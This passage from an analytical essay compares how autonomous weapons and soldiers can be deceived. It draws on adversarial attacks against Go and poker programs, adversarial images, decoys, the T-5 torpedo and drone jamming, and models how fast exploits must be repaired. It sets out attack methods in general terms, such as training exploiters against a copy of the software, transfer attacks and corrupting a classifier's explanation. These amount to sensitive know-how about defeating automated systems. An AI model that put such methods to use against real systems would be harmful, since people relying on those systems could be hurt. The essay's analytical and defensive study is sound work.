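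Some of these attacks were fragile. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 percent of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. The attack on the transformer took more computing to train than the program did, partly because the program had received little training and partly because most of the attacker's training carried over from the original attack. Its success still refutes the idea that KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against its own style may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

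The repairs also weakened the program's overall play. After nine rounds it was still superhuman, but the unrepaired KataGo beat it in 66 percent of games. The transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attacker as it grew stronger in training, at least when it examined few positions per move. Its better average play may have contributed to this.

Tseng and colleagues nevertheless think that a robust Go program may be possible. Training against a known attack takes little compute compared with finding a new one, so training against enough attacks might eventually protect a program from all of them. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a later network that mixes the two designs. The network handles rings better than most programs, but Tseng and colleagues note that it remains vulnerable to some of them. Its score on rings from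 old games can't show how it would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

They also propose a standard called "human-robust". A system fails it if an ordinarily skilled person, stepping in at some moment without hindsight, would consistently do much better. All the Go programs they tested fail, because an amateur can defend against these attacks virtually every time. Applied to weapons, this standard would be stricter than Heller's rule that the machine do at least as well as soldiers, because it compares the machine's worst moments with ordinary human performance. A weapon could make far fewer mistakes than soldiers overall and still fail. Soldiers might well fail the reverse test, since a machine could presumably do better than they would at some moments.

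### Poker and video games

A few years earlier, poker programs that ranked well in competition had also proved highly exploitable. In *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, Lisý and Bowling (2016) examined programs that included the second and third best in that year's main computer poker competition. They found that every program would lose more against its worst-case opponent than a player loses by folding every hand. In a two-player game, folding every hand loses only the forced bets, which average 0.75 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Programs that reduced computation by treating similar cards as identical would lose more than 3 big blinds per hand to their worst-case opponent.

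These programs had beaten other programs, not human champions, so they show only that a highly ranked program can have a large weakness. The most promising remedy also comes from poker. Libratus, a later program, beat top professionals using a method designed to approximate an unexploitable strategy, and both Go teams suggest that such methods may prove more robust than ordinary self-play. But a program can beat professionals without being close to unexploitable, so Libratus's win doesn't show how well the remedy works.

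On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, by two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that OpenAI then let the public play the program online for four days, to explore whether creative or unusual play could consistently exploit it. OpenAI Five won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games. Its 42 losses were to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. The win rate is slightly inflated because OpenAI counted games that the humans abandoned as wins for the program. The repeat winners may have found a flaw or may simply have played well. Either way, an enemy would copy the teams that won, so the average across all teams doesn't measure how well the program would do against that enemy.

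Angliss, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *VGC-Bench*, trained programs to play competitive Pokémon. In a restricted version of the game, with a single team of creatures, the programs could win against a professional, but opponents trained specifically to exploit the strongest programs won nearly every game. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a trained exploiter learned to beat every program tested in the fighting game Street Fighter more than half the time, though programs trained against other players were harder to exploit than one trained alone. The paper concludes that none of the programs came close to optimal play, but this doesn't follow from a win rate above one half, which could be as low as 51 percent.

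*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found a clearer improvement from training in a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a small three-player version, an opponent trained to exploit an early version of the program won about 1 unit per round, while one trained against later versions won only about 0.25. But 0.25 is again a minimum, because the later versions may have weaknesses that this exploiter was too weak to find.

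### The dogfights

The best-known contest between a program and a military pilot is DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes how eight finalists entered programs that flew simulated F-16s in close-range, one-on-one fights. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

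Five wins are a small sample. If the fights were independent, the wins show with 95 percent confidence only that the program would beat this pilot at least 55 percent of the time under these rules. The setup also favored the program. The program received the exact position and motion of both aircraft from the simulator, while the pilot had to follow his opponent through a virtual-reality headset. Both sides had only guns, and the program often made head-on gun attacks, which air force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide.

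Because the program received its information directly from the simulator, the pilot could not jam a sensor, release a decoy or hide. The trials therefore tested how well the program manoeuvred and aimed with complete information, and did not test for failures of machine vision. They also do not show that it could tell friend from foe, since the only other aircraft was always the enemy.

The pilot also had very little chance to study his opponent, because he fought it only five times, in one session. The ring attacker played about a million games before it reached full strength. As far as Wang and colleagues know, KataGo's human opponents had used the program for years without exploiting the flaw. If Heron's program had a similar weakness, five fights were unlikely to reveal it.

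DARPA and the US Air Force have since put such software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. In April 2024 they announced that it had flown against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023, and that the two had come within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could have taken over but did not need to during the dogfights. The flights showed that the software could work in a real aircraft, which the simulated trials had left in doubt. The announcement did not include a score. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of the flight software over 21 test flights, so nobody had a fixed version to study, and any score would have combined the results of several versions.

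### What the enemy would need

Human champions may also be exploitable. Poker professionals make a living by exploiting other players' habits, and *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that trains against opponents with common human-like faults, such as playing too aggressively or too cautiously. This is only indirect evidence about champions, because the program's designers wrote those opponents by hand. The Go experiments provide no evidence that champions are safe, because nobody has played a million games against one in search of a flaw, which would take about 115 years at an hour per game.

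A human champion has two advantages over KataGo against an enemy who studies him. The enemy can't practise against copies of him, as it can with KataGo, and he would change his play after losing three games to the same trick. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the trick keeps working until somebody retrains the network.

Any state could afford the Go attack, although defenders can also point to the enormous resources it took, and an insurgent group might struggle to match them. The attack used about 2,220 days of computing on one graphics processor of a type common in data centres. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $107,000, and a hundred processors would finish in just over three weeks. An earlier version of the attacker, trained with roughly half as much computing, won 94 percent of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 positions per move. *Robust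 Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a cheaper search that involves no training and quickly finds situations in which a program plays badly, although an enemy would still have to bring those situations about.

The million games are a bigger obstacle than the money. The researchers could run KataGo whenever they liked, and a game of Go is the same in simulation as on a board. An enemy would first need a working copy of the weapon's software. He might capture one, steal one or buy a commercial product that uses the same software, but encryption could stop him from running what he captures. He would then need a simulator that reproduces the weapon's sensors, the terrain and his own forces well enough that a trick that works in simulation also works in the field. The RAND study's drone test shows how easily the move from simulation to the field can go wrong.

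An enemy without a copy of the weapon would have to experiment in battle, where he gets perhaps hundreds of tries and people may die in each one. KataGo's history suggests that hundreds of tries may not be enough to discover an obscure flaw. Reusing a known flaw is much easier. After studying game records, the expert on the Go team needed only three attempts to reproduce one of the later ring attacks. Another took him more than 20, and the trick with the two stones never worked against a program that looked far ahead. A state with a captured weapon and a good simulator could search for a flaw, then teach soldiers to exploit it or pass it to an insurgent group that could never have found it.

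The enemy would have an easier task than the Go researchers in two respects. The researchers could only place stones, while the enemy can change what the weapon sees, where it has to fight and who else is present. The enemy also doesn't need to win 97 percent of the time. The last attacker in the nine-round series won 42 percent of games at the highest setting. The defence was less successful than this figure suggests, because an ordinary opponent of the attacker's general ability would have won practically none.

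## Putting the soldier through the same test

An army that decides against an autonomous weapon will send soldiers instead, and the enemy will study them too. Armies were deceiving each other long before anyone attacked a neural network. Historians have recorded many successful deceptions but seldom count the failed ones.

### Deceived commanders

In *Stratagem*, Whaley (1969) collected every case he could find of strategic surprise or strategic deception at the opening of a war, campaign or major battle between 1914 and 1968. He found 68 cases across 16 wars. He defined deception as an act intended to mislead, whether or not it worked, and surprise as an attack that the victim had not predicted. He also listed 47 tactical examples, but did not try to make that list complete.

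| | Strategic cases | Tactical examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and surprise | 49 | 25 |
| Surprise without deception | 11 | 19 |
| Deception without surprise | 7 | 3 |

Deception surprised the victim in 49 of 56 strategic cases (88 percent) and 25 of 28 tactical cases (89 percent). The strategic count omits one case that came too late to include. Whaley concluded that the deceiver almost always succeeds, even against a victim who is good at deception. British intelligence repeatedly fooled the Germans in the Second World War, yet it kept believing in Hitler's plan to invade Britain for more than a year after he had cancelled it.

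These percentages probably overstate how well deception works. In his introduction to the 2007 reprint, Whaley explains that about halfway through the research he began looking closely for deception whenever a source reported surprise. He had less reason to look for it in battles without surprise, so he is more likely to have missed deceptions that failed. Surprise can also have other causes, and he names secrecy, the victim's preconceptions and slow reactions. Measuring how much deception adds would require the rate of surprise without it. Whaley lists 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception. Together with the 19 tactical surprises without deception, they give a rate of 19 in 72, or 26 percent. But he did not draw these examples as a sample, and including more operations with neither would have lowered the rate.

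His finding about warnings is easier to interpret. In every case, the victim had received a more or less specific warning. Somebody had seen or heard something true, but the staff who compiled the reports, or the commander who read them, still reached the wrong conclusion. *Tactical Military Deception* (Van Vleet, 1985), a thesis that reanalyses Whaley's data for use by army divisions, therefore treats the enemy commander as the target of a deception. It also cites psychological research showing that the more firmly people expect something, the more they ignore or twist information that contradicts it.

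Whaley's data can't supply a value for *d*ₛ, the soldier's error rate on a target that carries a deception. Of his 168 cases and examples, only two involved an initial attacking force smaller than a division, or about 5,000 men. The data show how often generals misjudged where and when an attack would come, which is a different problem from the one a gunner faces when deciding whether a vehicle is a tank. Autonomous weapons would not remove the generals' problem, because someone still has to decide where to send them. An enemy who tricks that person into guarding the wrong beach can defeat the weapons without fooling their software.

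### Wooden launchers

Decoys are closer to the gunner's problem. Van Vleet describes a duel between two forces, blue and red, in which the first to hit the other wins. Blue puts out a dummy of itself. If the dummy looks more convincing than blue, red shoots at the dummy every time. If the two look identical, red has an even chance of choosing wrongly. With *n* identical dummies, red's error rate would be *n*/(*n* + 1), so four dummies would raise it to 80 percent.

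The calculation is the same whether red is a soldier or a machine, because a perfect copy fools both. Red could move closer to tell the dummy from the real thing, but that would give blue more time to shoot. A cheap drone can take this risk more easily than a tank crew can, which supports Arkin's argument that a robot doesn't need to protect itself.

Real cases rarely come with an agreed count. During NATO's air campaign in 1999, Yugoslav forces in Kosovo set out dummy tanks and guns. In September, NATO said its aircraft had hit 93 tanks. The following May, Newsweek reported that an American air force team had searched the ground and found only 14 destroyed tanks. The difference of 79 doesn't measure how many decoys worked, because the Yugoslav army could have towed damaged tanks away when it withdrew, and pilots may also have missed or hit the same tank twice. A decoy that worked fooled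 a pilot looking at a small image from a great height, and then the analysts who recorded the strike as a hit.

In August 2022, Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post that wooden replicas of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine had an obvious reason to advertise this success. If the account is right, the cameras on the Russian drones worked as intended, and the people who interpreted the pictures and ordered the strikes made the mistake. Since 2024, Russia has sent cheap decoy drones, such as the Gerbera, alongside its Shahed attack drones to make Ukrainian air defences waste ammunition. In this case the error starts with the radar, and its operators may have little other information.

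These cases show that people fall for good decoys, at least when they look from far away or through a sensor. They don't show whether a machine would have done better, because nobody has published a test of recognition software on the same pictures. The software would probably also misidentify a wooden launcher that fools a trained analyst.

### Altered pictures shown to people

Laboratory experiments can show people and machines the same deceptive pictures. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tried to make an attack on neural networks work on people too. Nobody can calculate the slope of the loss for a human brain, so they searched for changes that fooled ten networks at once. A change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another network, and they hoped the same would be true of a person. They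 also added a layer to the networks that blurred each picture near its borders, as the human eye does.

Thirty-eight people then had to choose between two answers, such as dog or cat. Each picture appeared for about 63 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random pattern to interrupt further processing. The attack could change each pixel by up to 32 of 256 brightness levels, four times the usual limit. A change that size was large enough to notice but too small to alter what an unhurried person would call the picture.

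Of the 35 people who sorted dogs from cats, 29 did worse on the altered pictures than on the originals. To check whether the changes had just made the pictures harder to see, the researchers also added the same changes upside down, so that they spoiled each picture about as much but no longer fit its contents. On average, people did worse with the changes the right way up. In another test, neither of the two answers offered was correct. People might see an aeroplane altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to call it a dog or a cat. They chose the answer the attack aimed for more often than chance would predict.

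With unlimited time, people generally named the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations. The brain has feedback connections that these networks lack, and with enough time those connections may make human vision more robust. Or people with plenty of time may be just as easy to fool, but only by attacks designed for a system with such connections. Only the first explanation would give soldiers a real advantage, and the experiment can't show which is correct.

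Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) found that changes to a picture too small to notice can influence human judgement, even when people have no time limit. They showed people two altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, although neither showed one. People chose the picture altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two brightness levels. But a slight bias in a forced guess is much less serious than a mistake about what the picture shows.

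*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) allows a more direct comparison. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a network that was right 74 percent of the time under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 47 percent for the best defence that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tested in 2018. They then ran a small study in which people classified pictures that had fooled the network, and estimated that people would get about 90 percent of all the attacked pictures right. If people also got right every picture that the network did, they would misread nearly four in ten of the pictures that fooled it.

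Bartoldson and colleagues don't blame people for these mistakes. They argue that if an attack alters a picture of a horse until viewers no longer see a horse, the old label no longer fits and the picture is invalid as a test. That makes sense for a benchmark, where there is only the picture to judge, but in war there is also a real object. A missile launcher is still a launcher after somebody paints it, and a soldier who no longer recognises it has made a mistake. By that standard, people were wrong on about 10 percent of the attacked pictures and the best network on 26 percent.

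The pictures in this collection are tiny, so the result may apply more to a target seen through a poor thermal sight than to one in plain view. But Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who fooled people with small changes to high-resolution photographs. In both studies, extra time did not always help, unlike in the 2018 experiment. The attacks in both studies came from networks trained to resist attack, and Gaziv and colleagues found that pictures made with such networks fool people more easily.

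This complicates the case for defending machines by adversarial training, which appears to make a network rely on features that people also use. Strange failures like the turtle should then become rarer, and a larger share of the remaining deceptions would fool a soldier too. The machine would still lag behind people for some time. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on these pictures with present methods would take about 3,000 years of computing on 25,000 advanced processors, so they expect progress to depend on better methods.

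### How hard anyone has searched

In these experiments, computers searched for pictures that would fool networks, and people saw only the finished pictures. People's answers did not guide the search, so none of the experiments looked for the worst case against people. The Go research shows how misleading it can be to test one opponent with attacks designed for another. The program trained to beat KataGo rarely beat other programs, but people using its method did beat them.

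A direct search on a person would be very slow. When Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence with the jumpy output, they estimated the slope from 20,000 small random changes. Each trial in the 2018 experiment took a little over three seconds, so a person would need about 18 hours without a break to judge 20,000 altered pictures. That would give a rough direction for one step of the search on one picture. The estimate would also be poorer than one from the network, because the network reports a probability each time, while the person only presses one of two buttons. The 38 people in the experiment gave at most 36,100 answers between them, since nobody completed more than 950 trials.

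The experiments therefore show only that human worst-case error is at least as high as the error they measured. They don't show that people are as fragile as networks, and they can't support a claim that people are robust, because nobody seriously tried to refute it. Guo and colleagues (2022), cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that neurons in the primate visual system are also susceptible to such attacks. This suggests some caution, though a neuron that responds wrongly doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision.

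The difficulty of the search also protects soldiers, because an enemy faces it too. A pattern of dots that made every sentry see a farmer as a gunman would not matter much in war if finding it took a billion answers from sentries. An enemy might avoid this by searching on a network that classifies images more as people do, as Gaziv and colleagues did. So far this works for photographs on a screen, and such a trick may fail outdoors, as the patterns in the RAND drone test did.

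Outside the laboratory, the search for ways to deceive people is slower and uses real feedback. Commanders try ruses, see whether they work and teach the successful ones to their successors. War on the Rocks' *Military Deception* points out that the deceiver starts with an advantage because he knows the truth and knows that his opponent is looking for signs of it. It adds that commanders have often hesitated to use deception, because the effort could go into fighting and a ruse that the enemy sees through is worse than useless. Even this unsystematic search has found many ways to deceive people, though it has not tried most of the inputs that a computer could.

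### Do the objections apply equally?

In *IEEE Spectrum*, the philosopher David Danks argues that people are far harder to fool than machines and that human performance is "strongly robust to adversarial attacks against AIs". People can still tell a turtle from a rifle, he writes, and a few pieces of tape on a stop sign don't make them drive through it.

This is correct for most published attacks, except the pictures from attack-resistant networks. But the claim concerns only attacks designed for machines. A wooden decoy launcher may easily fool a tired analyst even if a classifier can tell wood from steel.

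In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller writes that the objections about data and testing "apply equally to humans". In his view, they count against machines only if the problem is less serious for soldiers, and he says his critics offer no evidence that it is.

He answers the point about untested conditions but does not discuss an enemy who looks for weaknesses. Such an enemy can practise on a copy of a weapon's software but not on a copy of a sentry, so the machine's weaknesses may be much easier to find. Danks adds that armies most want to send machines into areas the enemy controls, because those are the most dangerous for soldiers. The enemy also has the most freedom there to arrange what the machine will see. Machines could therefore face a higher share of deceptive targets than soldiers do, even if the two were equally easy to fool.

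Accidents and misidentifications in past wars happened while real enemies were hiding, wearing civilian clothes and setting ambushes, so the human record already includes some of the effect of deception. Comparing that record with a machine's score on a range, which includes none of it, favours the machine. Psychological experiments avoid this problem, but they usually test people without an enemy too.

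The history of deception gives Heller some support. The victims Whaley studied included experienced commanders, and even constant warnings to be alert did not protect them. Heller also argues that armies are more likely to find ways to improve machines than to improve soldiers, because human biases are very hard to remove. An army whose software mistook a wooden launcher for a real one could add pictures of the wooden launcher to its training data. It would be harder to stop a general from believing what he already expects.

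Whaley was less pessimistic about people. He noticed that when intelligence analysts identified a dummy tank, they only corrected their count of real tanks. He found no case where they had mapped the dummies to work out what the enemy wanted them to believe, though he saw no reason they couldn't. If he was right, people fell for some deceptions because of poor methods, which an army can change.

Nobody has shown whether the search would hurt machines more, soldiers more, or both equally. Heller places the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, so under his own rule this uncertainty counts against that state. His complaint that critics offer no evidence of a difference is fair in a debate about machines in general, but it would not be enough to justify using a particular machine.

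### The soldier as a fail-safe

An army can also let the machine find the target and have a soldier approve the shot. Such a weapon is no longer autonomous in the sense used here, but it is a realistic alternative to using either the machine or the soldier alone. Bo argues that many states are planning to combine soldiers and machines in this way. Heller partly agrees, though he expects poorer states to replace soldiers with machines.

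Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, call the person in this arrangement a "fail-safe". They argue that a human operator would never make the mistake in their title, because the tiny changes that fool the software don't affect people. They also describe an experiment in which researchers used a cheap projector to shine light on a stop sign, which made software read it as a 30-mph speed limit. A person watching the same road could have corrected the software. Amoroso and colleagues accept that machines may one day make fewer mistakes than good soldiers on average. They would still keep the person, because even a better machine could make a disastrous error that a person would catch.

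The numbers from the break-even example show how much this could help. Suppose the machine mistakes 2 percent of ordinary civilians for fighters and 90 percent of civilians who carry a deception, while a soldier mistakes 12 and 30 percent. The weapon fires only if the soldier approves. Sometimes he examines the target himself and makes up his own mind, and otherwise he accepts the machine's answer. If his mistakes are independent of the machine's, the weapon wrongly fires at the following shares of civilians:

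| How often the soldier really checks | Ordinary civilians | Civilians who carry the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.2% | 27% |
| Half the time | 1.1% | 59% |
| One time in ten | 1.8% | 84% |
| Never | 2.0% | 90% |
| *Soldier without the machine* | *12.0%* | *30%* |

A soldier who always checks makes the pair better than either alone in both columns. Even a soldier who checks half the time helps considerably. If 15 percent of civilians carried the deception, the pair would wrongly fire at 9.7 percent of all civilians, compared with 15.2 percent for the machine alone and 14.7 percent for the soldier alone. But among the civilians who carry the deception, the pair matches the soldier alone only if he checks about 95 percent of the time.

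He is unlikely to keep that up. Heller acknowledges that a vast amount of research supports the existence and power of automation bias, the tendency to put too much faith in a machine's recommendations. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was acting on such a recommendation. Heller replies that the bias matters only when the machine is wrong. When it is right, the danger is undertrust, in which people ignore good advice. He therefore wants people in the loop only if the weapon can't be trusted.

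This rule is hard to apply when the enemy adapts. An operator whose machine is right 98 percent of the time learns that checking it is a waste of effort. If the enemy then introduces a trick that works 90 percent of the time, the operator will already be used to trusting a machine that is no longer reliable. An enemy who understood this might save the trick until operators were used to approving every shot.

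Checking also requires data the machine hasn't already interpreted. Danks recommends keeping people involved wherever possible, but he sees a limit with systems that sift large amounts of surveillance data. Some of them process images on the sensor itself and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may be gone by the time a person receives the report. Even if it survives, he warns, there may be no time to look at it. A person who sees only the label "missile launcher" has no more chance than the software of noticing the paint.

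The table also assumes that the person and the machine make errors independently, which may be wrong. War on the Rocks suggests that an army could use machine learning to design confusing scenes out of decoys, false radio traffic and carefully placed equipment that neither software nor human analysts could interpret. Nobody had demonstrated this on a battlefield, and the article's only example was a computer-generated image. But an ordinary wooden decoy launcher can already fool both the person and the machine, and when it does, a second opinion adds little.

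Designers could have the machine explain its answer so that the operator knows when to doubt it. But Amoroso and colleagues report that an attacker can corrupt the explanation too. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck, and the software still identified the truck correctly, but its explanation cited only the cloudy sky. A careful operator would distrust that answer and might refuse to fire at a real military truck, so an enemy could protect the truck even when the machine identifies it correctly.

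## Shared flaws and the speed of repair

An army that buys a thousand autonomous weapons will normally load the same software into all of them. A trick that fools one will probably keep fooling the rest until somebody corrects the software. Over a campaign, this shared flaw can matter more than the error rate in a single engagement.

### Identical copies

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, advises militaries to add up the damage that all weapons of one type could do if they began to fail at the same time. He compares autonomous weapons with weapons that need a person to approve each shot, not with soldiers, but identical copies of an autonomous weapon share the same flaws in either comparison.

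Suppose that a fleet engages 100 targets a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If the mistakes are independent, it averages two a day and makes ten or more on fewer than one day in 10,000. Now suppose that all its mistakes come from one shared flaw, which appears only in a certain kind of haze, and that this haze covers the battlefield on 2 percent of days. The fleet still averages two mistakes a day, but it makes none on 98 days out of 100 and gets all 100 targets wrong on the other two.

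Both fleets would get about the same score in a test spread over many days. In a test held on a single day, the flawed fleet would have a 98 percent chance of a perfect score, even if the testers showed it 10,000 targets. An enemy who discovers the flaw may be able to produce the same effect with smoke on the morning of his attack, instead of waiting for haze.

Scharre lists several ways an enemy could cause such a failure, including hacking, false signals and "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behavior. At worst, he writes, large numbers of weapons could attack their own side. The harm depends on how many shots the weapons can fire before somebody stops them. The Israeli Harpy, for instance, can circle for more than two and a half hours in search of radars and destroys itself on the one it attacks. Operators who notice a flaw can stop launching Harpies, but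 they may be unable to recall the ones in the air. If 40 are still flying, they could hit up to 40 wrong targets. A single reusable drone with several missiles could hit several wrong targets.

Scharre takes the Patriot's record in the 2003 Iraq war as a warning. In two of its 11 engagements, it shot down a friendly aircraft. The day after a crew shot down the British Tornado, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. Scharre thinks that without crews to halt it, the system could have shot down far more friendly aircraft. That is plausible, but it is a guess, because nobody used the Patriot that way in Iraq.

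### How far soldiers share their mistakes

Scharre writes that people "tend to be idiosyncratic", so thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same mistake in the same way. He gives no figures for this, and soldiers' mistakes can't be completely independent, because soldiers learn from the same manuals, follow the same doctrine and hear the same briefings.

Even a weak common cause has a large effect. Let *ρ* be the correlation between mistakes in any two engagements, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With *n* engagements and an error rate of *p*, the variance of the number of mistakes is

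*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

Soldiers who are wrong 12 percent of the time make 12 mistakes in 100 engagements on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is about 3 mistakes if *ρ* is 0 and about 11 if *ρ* is 0.1. Making 25 or 30 mistakes in 100 engagements would be almost unheard of if *ρ* is 0 but fairly ordinary if it is 0.1.

*Technical Intelligence From Allied Communications Intelligence*, a history by OP-20-G, the US Navy's wartime codebreakers, describes how an entire force shared a mistake. From the summer of 1942, German U-boats carried a receiver called Metox that warned them of Allied aircraft using radar. In February and March 1943 the Allies introduced radar with a wavelength of 10 centimetres, which Metox couldn't detect, and aircraft began to surprise U-boats more often. German technical staff suspected inaudible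 signals, then infra-red detectors, then radio emissions from Metox itself. They covered U-boats in special paint, and in August they banned Metox. They didn't discover the new radar until September, and the replacement receiver worked poorly until it got a better antenna the following February.

The flaw began in a machine, but it lasted half a year because people gave every crew the same wrong explanation. Individual captains did disagree, as Scharre would expect. On 7 March 1943 the captain of U-156 reported "A new kind of radar, Metox is useless", while others reported that aircraft were attacking without radar at all. The right answer was therefore available within weeks, but headquarters failed to use it. If identical weapons misread the same scene, they would all make the same mistake, so nobody would get even that early warning.

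### Repairing a fleet

Defenders of these weapons can reply that identical copies are also easier to repair. Once engineers fix one weapon's software, they can copy the fix to all the others, perhaps overnight, whereas an army has to retrain its soldiers one by one, and some will forget. Whether this advantage is enough depends on how quickly the enemy finds the next exploit.

Take the machine that is wrong 2 percent of the time on ordinary targets. Suppose that the enemy needs *S* days to find an exploit, which then makes the machine wrong 90 percent of the time for *R* days, until engineers repair it. The search then starts again. Averaged over the whole cycle, the machine's error is

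(0.02*S* + 0.90*R*) / (*S* + *R*)

If the search takes 20 days, the results are:

| Days until repair | Share of time under the exploit | Machine's average error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 33% | 31% |
| 20 | 50% | 46% |

A soldier who is wrong 12 percent of the time does better than the machine unless the repair takes less than about 2.6 days. With a 2.6-day repair, the machine is being exploited 11.4 percent of the time, which matches the break-even share of deceptive targets in the earlier calculation.

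The owner has to repair the machine in about an eighth of the time the enemy takes to find an exploit. Only the ratio between these two periods matters, so if both sides speed up equally, the average error doesn't change.

In the model, the number of engagements is the same every day, the enemy uses each exploit on every target as soon as he finds it, and each repair stops the exploit completely. New exploits also stay equally easy to find, but in practice they may become harder to find. If each search took 40 days, the owner would have about five days for each repair. But an enemy could start looking for the next exploit while the first one still works. If he then needed only five more days after each repair, the owner would have about 15 hours. The Go experiments give mixed evidence. New attacks beat every repaired program, but training a program against a known attack took far less computing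 than finding a new one.

The model is also biased toward soldiers, because in it the enemy never deceives them. Suppose instead that the enemy needs 60 days to find a ruse that makes soldiers wrong 60 percent of the time, and that retraining them takes 30 days. Their average error rate then rises to 28 percent, and the machine does better if its repairs take less than 8.4 days.

Repair time starts when the exploit first works, not when somebody reports it. The owner has to notice the failures, find their cause, correct the software, test the correction and install it. Copying the software to the whole fleet at once shortens only the last step, and it will spread any new flaw in the correction just as fast.

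An owner who can't repair the machine quickly can still stop using it. If soldiers take over one day after the exploit first works, and the repair takes another nine days, the average error over the 30 days is about 8 percent, which is better than using soldiers throughout. Scharre points out that stock exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall too fast, but war has no referee to call a halt. An army would have to build such a stop into its own weapons and keep enough soldiers ready to replace them. It would also have to expect an enemy to fake failures in order to get a working weapon withdrawn.

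### A torpedo that chased noise

The German T-5 torpedo of the Second World War is a good test of the model because it steered itself and the Allies recorded how they learned to fool it. A U-boat crew aimed it at a ship, and after running straight for a while, it turned towards the noise of the propellers. The Allies towed noisemakers behind their ships to attract it instead.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
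| Early 1943 | Allied intelligence learns that Germany is producing an acoustic torpedo |
| July 1943 | The United States has a towed noisemaker in production |
| 20–22 September 1943 | U-boats first use the torpedo, against two Atlantic convoys |
| 23 September 1943 | The British Admiralty issues an analysis of the attacks, with advice on tactics |
| January 1944 | American noisemakers come into general use on larger escort ships |
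| June 1944 | The US Navy captures two of the torpedoes |
| October 1944 | Trials with the captured torpedoes show that noisemakers protect well |

Most of these dates come from *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*, a postwar American analysis. Canada was even faster and had its own noisemaker within five days, according to *The Last Hurrah of the Wolf Packs*. Both navies had begun preparing before the torpedo appeared, and minesweepers already towed a similar device, two steel bars that clattered together in the water. The model's 20-day search therefore wouldn't apply to a weapon whose weakness the enemy can guess in advance.

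The Admiralty's advice also weakens the claim that an army has to retrain people one by one. The advice came out a day after the battle, and a captain could follow it as soon as he read it. An order is enough for some corrections, although others require long training.

Germany was much slower to respond. Noisemakers were still reducing the torpedo's effectiveness in the second half of 1944, about a year after its first use, although OP-20-G also attributes the reduction to generally harder conditions for U-boats. German commanders reportedly received orders not to fire near a noisemaker unless they were almost directly behind the target. The orders changed how commanders used the weapon and ruled out many of the shots Germany had built it for.

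Poor information about results may have contributed to the delay. After the first battle, a German order claimed 12 escorts sunk, when the true number was three. As late as January 1945, the Japanese naval attaché in Berlin was reporting a hit rate of 43 percent, while the American analysis concluded that only a small percentage of the torpedoes had hit. Some exploded in a ship's wake, and a submerged crew could easily have mistaken such an explosion for a hit. The owner of an autonomous weapon may have the same difficulty if the main evidence of what the weapon destroyed comes from the weapon itself.

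The Allies didn't fully understand their own success either, so an enemy can use an exploit for months without knowing why it works. In the October trials the torpedo swung widely from side to side behind the noisemaker, which kept it away from the ship. Engineers explained this only after the war. The torpedo turned when one of its two underwater microphones picked up a stronger signal than the other. The difference had to be much larger for the clatter of the noisemaker's bars than for steady propeller noise, so the torpedo turned too late.

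A second version of the T-5 had different electronics. The British suspected that it might not swing in the same way, so they towed their noisemakers twice as far behind the ship as the Americans did. Differences between weapons can force an enemy to prepare for several designs. In the model, if half the fleet ran software that the exploit didn't affect, the machine's error under the exploit would be 46 percent instead of 90, and the owner would have nearly six days to repair it instead of 2.6. But an attack on one image recognition network often works on others, so two programs with similar training might both fail.

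The American analysis counts 32 probable T-5 hits on escort ships. Seven of these ships were towing noisemakers, three were moving slowly enough to be quiet, and 22 probably had no protection. These numbers don't give a failure rate for noisemakers, because the record doesn't show how many escorts towed them safely past a U-boat.

### Jamming and fog in Ukraine

Pilots steer most of the small drones in Ukraine by radio, so Russia and Ukraine have spent much of the war jamming each other's signals. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) traces how this developed. During 2023, jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems weighing several tonnes to portable devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. In 2024, drones appeared that trailed a thin optical cable, which radio jamming can't affect. By 2025, some drones had cameras and software that could steer them through the last few hundred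 metres if the pilot lost contact. Makers of satellite navigation equipment also improved their antennas until ordinary jamming largely stopped working, and jamming units began sending false coordinates instead.

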